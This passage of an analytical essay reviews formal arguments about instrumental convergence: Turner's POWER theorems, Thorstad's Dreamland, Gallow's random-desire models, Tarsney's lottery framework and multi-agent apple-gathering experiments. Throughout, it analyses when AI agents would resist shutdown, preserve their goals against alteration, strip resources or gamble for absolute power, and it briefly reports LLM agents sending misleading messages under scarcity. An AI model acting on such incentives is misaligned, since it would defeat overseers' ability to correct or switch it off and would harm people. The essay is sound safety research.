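| Ten times as many behind both | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The last three environments are equally rich, with 100 outcomes each. In one, convergence on the first door is nearly total, in another it has reversed, and in the third it is unchanged. If the first door stands for survival and the second for shutdown, it is natural to assume the first of these environments, since most discoveries and inventions are useful only to an agent that is still running. This reasoning doesn't carry over to every proposed convergent goal. A new technology might multiply what an agent can do with a large stock of resources, or with very few.

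Adding options behind both doors in the same proportion doesn't change breadth (the share of goals for which the first door is better). It does reduce how much an average agent would give up to go through that door. With uniform values, the best of 9 outcomes exceeds a single outcome by 0.40 on average. With ten times as many outcomes behind each door, the first door is still better for nine goals in ten, but the best of 90 exceeds the best of 10 by only about 0.08.

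### From a bare majority to *n* to one

The first theorems guarantee only that the larger set of options is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the smaller set, so its share could be just 50.1%. Turner and colleagues thought more complex environments probably create stronger incentives, and asked whether a million ways of swapping rewards would guarantee more than a single way does.

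Turner and Tadepalli proved that they would. Suppose that each goal that leads an agent to choose A over B can be rearranged in *n* ways that lead it to choose B instead, and that all the resulting goals are distinct. Then every orbit contains at least *n* times as many goals favoring B as favoring A. Leaving ties aside, B's share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1). In the example of the doors, each of the *k* outcomes behind the first door provides one swap, so the minimum share is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is also the exact share.

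In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) summarizes the result: as the power at stake grows, a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking. This is the closest these theorems come to confirming Armstrong's claim about richness. But they show only that a guaranteed minimum share rises with *n*. An environment with *n* = 1 might have an actual share of 95%, and one with *n* = 4 might have exactly 80%, so a higher *n* doesn't by itself prove that convergence is stronger.

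### Agents that don't optimize

The other advance in Turner and Tadepalli is to drop the assumption that agents choose optimally. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging its inputs turns choices of A into choices of B. The input may be a utility function, but it can also be something else. Several very different versions of Pac-Man qualify:

- one that picks the outcome with the highest utility;
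- one that picks the outcome with the lowest utility;
- one that picks an outcome at random;
- one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1.

A Pac-Man that always chooses death, whatever the input, doesn't qualify, and the theorem tells us nothing about it.

The theorem is so general that it covers more than instrumental convergence. An agent that picks at random among three outcomes, two of which involve being alive, will survive two times out of three, even though survival isn't a means to anything for that agent. Like the earlier count of resource-gathering acts, the theorem's result partly reflects how we have grouped the options.

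In their warm-up example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player's first move can be down, up, left, right or jump. If an agent picks whichever move has the highest immediate reward, then at least four times as many rearrangements favor one of the other moves as favor down. This count is correct, but "anything except down" isn't a convergent instrumental goal. The count becomes evidence of such a goal when one set of options is larger because of something the agent has obtained or kept, as it is when Pac-Man stays alive.

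With a trained agent, the input is the reward function that its developers use in training. The training process has to be retargetable, while any power-seeking would be a property of the agent it produces. Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget, and that this will strengthen the tendency to seek power. If they are right, anyone comparing a poor environment with a rich one should use the same training method in both.

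### Options that add nothing

Some additions to an environment don't count as options in the sense that the theorems need. The clearest example is an outcome that nearly duplicates another. If the 99 outcomes behind the first door all have practically the same value to the agent, they count as only one outcome, and the share of goals favoring that door falls from 99% to about 50%. If they fall into three groups of near-duplicates, the share is about 75%. The formula should use the number of outcomes that the agent values differently, which depends on its goal as well as on the environment.

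An option also gives the agent no reason to act now if the option will still be available later. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01. A thousand new rooms that an agent can enter and leave freely raise its POWER almost equally wherever it stands. They give the agent more reason to avoid shutdown, which would close them all, but not to prefer one corridor to another. The theorems are therefore most useful for irreversible actions, such as breaking a vase, which most goals give an agent reason not to do right away.

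The agent must also be able to find the option. In another of their examples, an agent first chooses between two branches. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to reach. The second leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion possible actions. An ideal planner has more options in the second branch, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never discover the two hidden outcomes, so it has more usable options in the first. With uniform values, POWER at the start is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows about three outcomes, and 5/6 for one that knows about all five. Adding options therefore doesn't enrich an environment for agents that can't find them, and learning can give agents more usable options even if the environment stays the same.

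### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, uses option-counting to argue against the conclusion that most agents will resist shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, so nothing the agent does there affects anyone.

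If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, and the theorems imply that most goals favor entering it. Suppose an agent can reach nine outcomes by staying active and one by shutting down, so 90% of goals favor staying active. If Dreamland replaces shutdown and has 91 states, only 9% of goals favor staying active.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remedy the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this second response plausible but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a hundred dream states are worth no more than one shutdown state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is no longer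 much evidence about whether agents will avoid it.

The remedy on the first horn of the dilemma works only on agents that care about the differences between ways of counting sheep as much as differences in the outside world. A developer who could instill such preferences could presumably make an agent content to be switched off, and wouldn't need Dreamland.

The better reply is to accept the second horn but count outcomes the agent values differently instead of states. For a machine that wants paperclips, all 91 dream states contain the same number of paperclips, so they count as one outcome. The nine outcomes outside may each contain a different number. Then 90% of goals again favor staying active, provided that goals about the outside world are otherwise random. For an agent that cares about the content of its own dreams, however, Dreamland really is the richer environment.

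This reply saves the conclusion by adding the premise that agents' goals distinguish among outcomes in the world more finely than among outcomes after shutdown. The theorems don't supply that premise, so Thorstad is right about what they prove on their own. The premise is modest for machines that people build to do something in the world, though how closely such machines' goals resemble random ones is a separate question. Dreamland also shows that making an environment richer by adding states can make nearly every goal favor harmless inactivity, if the agents care about the differences between those states.

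### Regions and resources

Resources do not appear in any of these theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad, following Gallow, objects that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly. Their universe has separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Resources include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy, so a means of space travel counts as a resource if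 the agent needs it to affect distant regions.

Their theorems concern a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions there that returns the resources the agent puts in and eventually yields more, as solar panels can produce more energy than it took to make them. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan doesn't use, then at least one optimal plan includes taking resources from the region. If the resources gained would also let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, *every* optimal plan includes taking some.

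A third theorem covers regions the agent does care about. Suppose the agent can reach a utility of 100 in the other regions without taking one region's resources, and 107 with them. Every optimal plan takes resources from that region if the difference between its best and worst states is worth only 5 to the agent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this if the difference is worth 10.

The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, helps show when additional regions would make resources more useful. Each region is a row of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently scrambled. Scrambling a bit yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one. Suppose an agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which has six 1s and four 0s, and doesn't care about region H, which has ten unscrambled bits. It scrambles four bits in H to get the four units of energy it needs, and has no use for more.

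Now add a region B with ten 0s, and let the agent value 1s there as much as in A. The agent could use fourteen units of energy, but H can supply only ten. It scrambles every bit in H and then sacrifices two of the remaining 0s in A and B to fix two others. If the agent instead cares as little about the new region as it does about H, it still needs only four units, and it may take them all from the new region and leave H alone. More regions therefore increase an agent's use for resources when they contain something it wants to change but doesn't yet have enough resources to change. When they only add to the supply, an agent with limited needs may take less from any one region.

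Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the far greater supply of energy in space isn't enough reason to think a powerful AI would ignore Earth. One would have to show that stripping Earth as well would use more resources than it yields, and each square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. Their argument is good if the agent can always use more energy, but it fails for an agent like the first one in the Bit Universe, which needs four units and can get them elsewhere.

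The model also leaves out some of the drawbacks of gathering resources that matter most in practice. The agent acts in every region at once and cares only about the final state, so gathering resources never delays anything it values, whereas in Gallow's example it would delay the milk. The theorems also guarantee only that the agent takes *something* from a region, not everything. The near-total stripping in the Bit Universe requires enough 0s elsewhere to use up the energy.

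Thorstad finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to his lack of concern for the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He adds that designers could give the region where humans live a high weight in the agent's utility function, so that the agent would prefer to move resources *into* that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that the agent would still change the region. In the Bit Universe, it changes nearly every 0 there to a 1 or scrambles it, whatever the inhabitants would have preferred. Agents with different weights thus converge on using resources wherever doing so can get them something they value, but not on which region to take the resources from.

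## Finer goals and more trade-offs: why a richer environment could weaken convergence

Counting options favors convergence when goals concern only where an agent ends up. But in a richer environment, agents' goals can also differ in more ways. Agents can care about how they reached a result, or about details that a simpler environment doesn't contain. They also have more kinds of ability to gain, so they must more often give up one to get another.

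### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow represents Sia's desires by giving each "world", or way everything might turn out, a number for how well it would satisfy her. It matters how finely we describe these worlds. In a *small-world* decision, some world could result from either of two acts. For example, "Sia has an apple" could result from her buying the apple or stealing it. In a *grand-world* decision, the description of a world includes the act that led to it, so no world can result from two different acts. Sia can then care about whether she stole the apple as well as whether she has it.

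Suppose that for every world there is an act certain to bring it about, and that one further act might bring about any of these worlds. In the small-world version, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, because Sia can pick the world she likes best. But in the grand-world version, she might prefer not to know what the future holds, which would make the uncertain act the best one. Gallow proves that for any act in a grand-world decision, there are infinitely many desires that make it the single best choice.

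The proof assigns one number to every world in which Sia performs the act and a lower number to every other world. This amounts to a desire to perform the act for its own sake, so the result shows that such desires are possible but not that they are common.

Gallow thinks that real agents face grand-world decisions. A machine that calculates digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than pause to turn humanity's atoms into something else, and a description of the world that left out the pause would hide that preference. He is right that the description has to include drawbacks like lost time. But a finer description also lets an agent have arbitrary preferences about its own acts, and randomly chosen goals will include such preferences. These two effects are easy to confuse, and only the first is obviously realistic.

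### Fifty-fifty between any two acts

If Sia's desires are random in Gallow's sense, she is equally likely to prefer either of two acts whose expected consequences differ. This is because any set of desires can be reflected around the average, so that a world 3 points above average becomes a world 3 points below. The reflected desires reverse every preference between acts and are just as probable as the originals. The result holds in small and grand worlds, however many outcomes there are.

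With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be the best. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might produce, so an act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds is nearly always middling, while an act with a certain result may be far better or worse than average. Acts that leave less to chance are therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

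Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia performs act A. The measure is 1 for an act with a certain result and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely results. If the desirability of each world follows the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution, then in a grand-world decision an act's chance of being best rises with this number. In his illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. We can work out an exact case by comparing one act whose result is certain with two acts that each have four equally likely results. The certain act is best for 39.8% of goals and each of the others for 30.1%.

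This effect has limits. No act is best for more than half of random goals, because the best act must beat every rival, and an act beats any particular rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is the probability for an act so uncertain that its expected utility is always average, since such an act is best only when all *n* − 1 rivals are below average.

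| Number of acts | Equal share | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 50% |

A guaranteed minimum limits convergence less as the number of acts grows, because it falls much faster than the equal share does. With three acts, the least popular one gets at least three-quarters of an equal share, but with ten it might get only a fiftieth. Having more acts to choose from therefore leaves more room for convergence, even though it also gives agents more ways to differ.

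Finer detail has a different effect. Suppose we split every world into ten equally likely versions that differ in some detail, and Sia's desires about the ten versions are independent. Every act's ‖P_A‖ falls by the same factor, √10, so breadth doesn't change, and each act is best for the same share of goals as before. But the acts' expected utilities are only about a third as far apart, because Sia is averaging over more worlds, so she will give up less to get her first choice instead of her second.

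Gallow doubts that the preference for certainty favors anything on Bostrom's list. If Sia improves her intelligence, she can't be sure what she will later choose, so self-improvement seems to leave more to chance. Staying alive may also leave more to chance if she is a novel and disruptive agent. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them depends on how they respond, which is hard to predict.

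### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Bostrom's list mostly concerns things an agent would use later, so decisions with several stages are a better test. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent makes them. A *resolute* agent chooses a complete plan at the start and follows it, even if departing from it later would have higher expected utility. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that into account now. Gallow notes that an agent able to bind its future self to a plan will behave like a resolute one.

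He finds a bias toward desire preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Suppose Sia will choose between two things, *a* and *b*, and can first change her desires in a way that would make her choose *a*. Suppose also that she cares only about which thing she gets. Under half of random goals, she prefers *b* and so favors keeping her desires. Under the other half, she prefers *a* and is indifferent, since she gets *a* either way. If she settles ties by flipping a coin, she keeps her desires 75% of the time.

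In the grand-world version, Sia can also care about what her desires are. She can keep them and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If the values of these three worlds come from the same distribution, one of the two in which she keeps her desires is best 67% of the time, down from 75% with the coarser description. The share falls because, under some random goals, she values having the new desires.

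Having more things to choose from has the opposite effect. With *k* things instead of two, the small-world share is 1 − 1/(2*k*) and the grand-world share is *k*/(*k* + 1). For ten things these are 95% and 91%, so both rise and the gap narrows. Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He accepts that Sia may resist being shut down by people who want to alter her desires, but adds that people might also help her satisfy them, depending on what she desires.

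The other bias is toward acts that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes of independent value, a resolute Sia has five plans, and four of them begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other four. Either way, she waits under 80% of random goals.

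This bias can favor danger. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow observes that Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, since playing may lead to further choices. The size of the effect depends on how finely she distinguishes the endings:

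- If there is only one round, half of random goals favor playing.
- If there are up to two rounds, and she values each possible ending independently, about 64% of goals favor playing at least once. (This assumes normal distributions with the same spread.)
- If she cares only whether she is alive at the end, half of goals favor playing however many rounds there are.

The second round matters only because Sia can value surviving one round differently from surviving two or none. The example shows that a preference for later choices isn't always a preference for survival. But it is contrived, because the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing more to decide. Usually, an agent that refuses a dangerous game still has choices to make afterward, which it would lose by dying, so the same bias favors refusing.

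### Technology in a model without technology

A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that none of his models include acts like the ones on Bostrom's list. Instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, and a one-off choice between two acts leaves no later choices to prepare for. The commenter proposed a model with a million time steps, in which a list of 1,000 numbers describes the state of the world. An ordinary act changes one number by 0.01. If the agent first improves its technology, each act changes a number by 0.1 instead.

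Gallow replied that his result covers this model too. A resolute agent with random desires is just as likely to prefer any one plan to any other, including a plan that begins with better technology. He saw two opposing biases, one toward plans that begin with an act leading to more choices and one against plans with less predictable results, and said he had no idea which would be stronger.

The commenter correctly answered that comparing two particular plans is the wrong test, because the best plan for nearly every goal might begin with improving technology even though any two plans are equally likely to be preferred. In the example of the two doors, each outcome behind the first door is only as likely to be preferred as the single outcome behind the second, but the best outcome for most goals is still behind the first door.

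A smaller version of the commenter's model shows that it still needs more than a better test. The world is a single number that starts at 0, and the agent has ten steps. It must either move the number up or down by 0.01 at every step, or spend the first step on technology and then make nine moves of 0.1 up or down. Without the technology, it can finish on any of 11 values from −0.10 to 0.10. With it, it can finish on any of 10 values from −0.9 to 0.9. Only −0.1 and 0.1 are on both lists.

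| How the agent values the final number | Goals favoring technology | Goals favoring small moves | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value has an independent, random worth | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| The closer to a random target between −1 and 1, the better | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Technology gives the agent a far wider range of numbers but no additional endings. If the values of neighboring numbers are unrelated, the wider range doesn't help, and the agent loses one ending by using a step to get technology. But if neighboring numbers have similar values, the 11 endings close to 0 are worth nearly the same, so most agents want the technology.

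The disagreement therefore depends on Gallow's condition that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. Other readers of the draft rightly criticized this condition, since an agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will presumably also like one with a million and one. Gallow's proofs are sound, but his failure to find a bias toward technology or resources is weak evidence about agents that value similar worlds similarly.

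### Goals over whole histories

In the small model, better technology changes what an action achieves without changing how many actions are available. Turner examined an extreme version of this, in which goals can depend on everything an agent does and observes, and concluded that convergence disappears.

In a similar example, an agent first decides whether to stay on or switch itself off. At each of the next nine steps, it presses one of four buttons, each of which puts a different picture on a screen. If it has switched itself off, it still presses the buttons, but they do nothing and the screen stays blank. The table shows how many alternatives each decision leaves, assuming the agent's values for them are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

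| What the goal ranks | Alternatives after staying on | Alternatives after switching off | Goals favoring staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last picture | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The whole sequence of pictures | 262,144 | 1 | more than 99.999% |
| The whole sequence of pictures and button presses | 262,144 | 262,144 | 50% |

Making the episode longer doesn't affect convergence in the first row. It strengthens convergence in the second, because each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by four. It has no effect in the third, because the number of alternatives grows equally fast on both sides. Swapping the values of matching sequences turns any goal that favors staying on into one that favors switching off. Turner remarks that the best policies for such goals tend to look like random twitching.

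Structure in the goal restores convergence. If the agent values only the pictures, the third row turns into the second. If it cares mostly about the pictures and slightly about the button presses, the share lies somewhere in between. Goals that people would recognize as goals generally have this structure, while random goals over whole histories almost never do. A paperclip maker, for example, ranks histories by how many paperclips they contain, so it treats vast numbers of different button sequences as equally good.

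A richer environment can also remove convergence. Suppose the machine keeps a permanent log of every button press, including those made after it has switched itself off, and the agent's goal concerns only the machine's final state. The log makes every sequence lead to a different final state, so a random goal over final states behaves like one in the third row. The environment is richer in that it has far more distinct outcomes, but the share of goals favoring staying on has fallen from 80% to 50%.

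The third row makes the odd assumption that a machine goes on pressing buttons after it is switched off. If it instead does nothing more, only one history follows switching off, and random goals over histories favor staying on as strongly as in the second row. Turner's argument therefore does little to undermine convergence on survival in the ordinary sense. It is more effective against convergence on means that make each act more powerful without increasing the number of acts, such as better technology or more energy. This fits Gallow's results, in which random goals favor having more choices later but not having more resources.

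Real agents may still care about some acts for their own sake. Tarsney concedes that if an agent can have a strong aversion to seeking power, no goal can be absolutely convergent. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two may cancel out and leave some tendency toward power. This doesn't apply to an agent that developers have successfully trained not to seize control, because they have deliberately made aversion more likely than attraction.

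### Power that expands every option

Tarsney also offers the best positive result for this side of the debate, because it doesn't depend on counting anything. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes) and compares positions by the sets of lotteries available from them.

In the simplest comparison, a stronger position offers every lottery that a weaker one does, and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose the stronger position, but not certain to, because it may have no use for the added lotteries. In a more demanding comparison, the stronger position must extend the set of lotteries in every direction. Tarsney proves that a random agent will choose such a position with probability 1.

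Suppose there are three outcomes. In the weaker position, the agent can give any one of them a 40% chance, leaving 30% for each of the others. In the stronger position, it can give any one of them 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. Write *M* for the value of the agent's favorite outcome and *m* for the average value of all three. The weaker position is worth 0.9*m* + 0.1*M* and the stronger one 0.6*m* + 0.4*M*, so the agent gains

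0.3 × (*M* − *m*)

by moving to the stronger position. This is positive for every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The same reasoning works in general: whatever the agent would do in the weaker position, the stronger one lets it shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

Gallow anticipated results like Tarsney's and considered them uninteresting. If "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends that requires no sacrifice, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles that require no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but not empty. They imply that every agent with real preferences will accept *some* risk to reach a position that expands its options in every direction. They also cover several familiar convergent goals. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and produce the same result as if it had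 died, and it can produce many other results too. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it, so the information never removes a lottery from its options. Money, energy and computing power come close to expanding options in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealization.

In the example, an agent's gain depends on how much it prefers its favorite outcome to the average one, so breadth is 100% even though how much an agent will give up can be arbitrarily close to zero.

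The main weakness is that such comparisons seldom apply. Tarsney says that most choices, perhaps all, involve trade-offs, opening some possibilities and closing others. Gallow points out that even a longer menu of options has drawbacks, since it takes more time to consider and may cause resentment among those with fewer.

A rough calculation suggests that richer environments might make these trade-offs more common. Suppose two positions differ in several abilities, and each position is equally likely to be better for any given ability, independently of the others. With *d* abilities, the probability that one position is better in every respect is 1/2ᵈ⁻¹, which is 50% for two abilities, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. Under these assumptions, each additional ability halves the share of cases in which Tarsney's strongest result predicts anything.

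But abilities are often related. If money can buy speed, information and protection, an agent with more money may be better off in all three, and adding a fourth thing to buy doesn't change that. A richer environment therefore weakens this kind of convergence much more when it adds abilities an agent has to acquire separately than when it adds new uses for a resource the agent already wants.

### Two kinds of power

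Tarsney shows that positions can, to some extent, be ranked despite trade-offs by comparing how wide a range of outcomes an agent can bring about from each, ignoring *which* outcomes they are. If swapping the labels on the outcomes would place all the lotteries available from one position well inside the set available from another, random agents are more likely to choose the second position, though no longer certain to.

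If the swapped set is merely part of the larger one, there may be no tendency at all. In his counterexample, going up leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries:

- a 1/3 chance of outcome 1, 1/2 of outcome 2 and 1/6 of outcome 3;
- a 1/6 chance of outcome 1, 2/3 of outcome 2 and 1/6 of outcome 3.

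Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, and agents with the opposite preference go down, so the split is even. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions can do the job. His proof uses two positions that give an agent different kinds of power. With ten outcomes, they work as follows:

- *Blocking*: the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a 1/9 chance.
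- *Boosting*: the agent gives one outcome a 3/12 chance, and each of the other nine has a 1/12 chance.

An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Blocking the bad outcome guarantees it a good one, while boosting a good outcome leaves a 1/12 chance of the bad one, so it prefers to block. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It prefers to boost its favorite, which gives it a 3/12 chance of that outcome, because blocking one of the others gives it only a 1/9 chance.

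| Agent | Expected utility from blocking | Expected utility from boosting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with all but one outcome | 1 | 11/12 | Blocking |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/9 | 3/12 | Boosting |

Suppose one population consists almost entirely of easily pleased agents and another almost entirely of hard-to-please agents, and neither population as a whole favors any outcome over another. Both can satisfy Tarsney's conditions for random goals. Ranking blocking above boosting is wrong for the hard-to-please population, and the reverse ranking is wrong for the easily pleased one. Ranking the two positions equally also fails, because even weak convergence would then require both populations to split evenly between them. Predicting which kind of power random agents will prefer therefore requires knowing more about how their goals are distributed.

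For these two positions, an agent prefers blocking if the average value of the ten outcomes is more than 60% of the way from the worst value to the best. If the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 11% of goals meet this condition, and the other 89% favor boosting.

The same calculation shows that adding outcomes doesn't always weaken agreement. In Tarsney's general version, blocking leaves each remaining outcome with a chance of 1/(*n* − 1), while boosting gives one outcome a chance of 3/(*n* + 2) and each of the others 1/(*n* + 2). With 100 outcomes, the threshold rises to 66%. Values drawn uniformly almost never average that much, so practically every goal in that population favors boosting. If the values cluster near the top of the range instead, practically every goal favors blocking. As the number of outcomes grows, agents within each population agree more, but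 the first population favors boosting and the second favors blocking.

An agent that can have both kinds of power doesn't have to choose between them. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects this result to matter much less in a world with many powerful agents, where none can get close to absolute power.

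Even when absolute power is within reach, agents will differ greatly in how much they would risk for it. Suppose both of the agents above are in the boosting position and can gamble on absolute power, with failure worth 0. The easily pleased agent already expects 11/12, so it will accept at most about an 8% risk of failure. The agent that wants only one outcome expects 3/12, so it will accept a risk of up to 75%.

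## Rival agents: how competition changes what it pays to do

An agent on its own loses options only through its own choices or bad luck. Other agents can take options away from it, and they can also offer it new ones. Armstrong's claim treats competition as a single thing that an environment can have more or less of, but the word covers at least three circumstances:

- *Scarcity*: there is too little of something for everyone to carry out their plans.
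- *Rivalry*: one agent's gain in ability to reach its goals is another's loss.
- *Threat*: an agent has reason to think that others might harm it, whatever they want.

Scarcity, conflicting goals and threats can each occur without the others. A castaway with one bottle of water faces scarcity but has no rivals. Two chess players have directly opposed goals, though neither is short of anything. Two armed neighbors who both want peace, but can't tell what the other wants, face a threat even though their goals don't conflict.

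Each of these circumstances also gives agents with unrelated goals a different reason to act alike. If energy is scarce, the paperclip maker and the machine that computes digits of pi both have reason to take it before anyone else does. If they are rivals, each has reason to weaken the other, even when it gains nothing it can use. If either might attack, both have reason to build defenses and perhaps to strike first. Competition could therefore lead agents to converge on hoarding, on disempowering others or on self-defense, and a change that encourages one of these may discourage another.

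One agent can also have power without anyone else lacking it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them proposed other toppings, the rest would defer. Each can therefore bring about any possible order, so each has absolute power in Tarsney's sense. The friends become rivals when they want different toppings and refuse to give way, because one of them can then be sure of her choice only if nobody else can block it. Tarsney leaves the question of when agents have reason to disempower one another to later work.

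### Scarcity: fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied scarcity with a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a fixed period. Hits earn no points, so an agent gains from firing only by having the apples to itself while the other is gone. Both agents learned by trial and error, using neural networks that estimate how much reward will follow each action, and neither reasoned about what the other was learning.

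After 40 million training steps, agents fired the beam more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

A rough calculation shows why scarcity has this effect and where it stops. Suppose two agents split whatever apples grow, and each can pick at most one per step. Suppose also that an attacker must spend 10 steps chasing and aiming, without picking anything, to remove its rival for 25 steps.

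| Apples growing per step | Attacker's apples per step when sharing | Attacker's apples per step when alone | Gain over 25 steps | Cost of 10 steps | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 6.25 | 7.5 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 12.5 | 5 | +7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1 | +1.5 |

Attacking becomes worthwhile as apples get scarcer, but in this table the net gain is largest when there are just enough apples for one agent, because there is little to win in the poorest environment. If an attack also carried a risk worth 2 apples, agents would attack when one apple grew per step but not when 0.2 did, so more scarcity doesn't always mean more conflict.

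In Wolfpack, the same researchers' other game, two wolves chase prey, and when one catches it, the other is also rewarded if it is close enough. Larger shared rewards and a larger capture area led the wolves to hunt together more often. Although the two games are structured differently, both became a prisoner's dilemma when Leibo and colleagues reduced each to a single choice between a cooperative and an uncooperative policy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Predicting how a change to the environment will affect conflict therefore requires knowing both the payoffs and what agents must do, step by step, to cooperate or fight.

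A later experiment followed conflict as it developed. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put twelve agents in an orchard where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby. If agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there again until the game restarts. A hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. Training went through three phases:

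- For about 900 games, apples were plentiful, and the agents learned not to use the beam because it brought them nothing.
- They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard in every game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- After about 1,500 games, they discovered that removing a rival pays when apples are very scarce. They went on to attack in conditions of greater and greater abundance.

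In the last phase the harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level, because at any moment the beam was keeping some agents out of the orchard. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. Competition had created the scarcity, and the scarcity started fighting that continued after the apples came back, so the last phase was violent even though apples were as plentiful as in the peaceful first phase.

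The researchers also ran a version in which only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did, while moving around a smaller part of the map. It held enough land for itself but didn't try to control the whole orchard.

These experiments provide less evidence about instrumental convergence than they seem to, because in each game all the agents have the same kind of final goal. In the apple games, each agent wants more apples for itself. The results show how far agents will go to get something they already want, but not what share of final goals would lead an agent to want it. In simulations with language-model agents, the effect of scarcity varied. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents low on stock sent more misleading messages, though the link weakened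 when other models judged the messages. In *The Energy Society* (2026), halving the number of jobs hurt larger models but not small ones. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), the effect of more sophisticated agents depended on the capacity available per agent.

### Rivalry: when POWER adds up to a constant

Turner's measure of power, POWER, was designed for a single agent. To extend it, one has to say what everyone else is doing. Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, use a *Bayesian game*, in which each player privately learns its type, which determines what it wants, and all players then act at once. Take any set of strategies for the players. A player's POWER is the best expected reward it could get by changing only its own action while the others keep to their strategies, averaged over its possible types.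 In symbols, with *r*ᵢ for player *i*'s reward and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else:

POWERᵢ = E[max over *a* of *r*ᵢ(*a*, σ₋ᵢ)]

Their theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number *c* whatever happens. In such a game,

POWER₁ + POWER₂ + … + POWERₙ ≥ *c*

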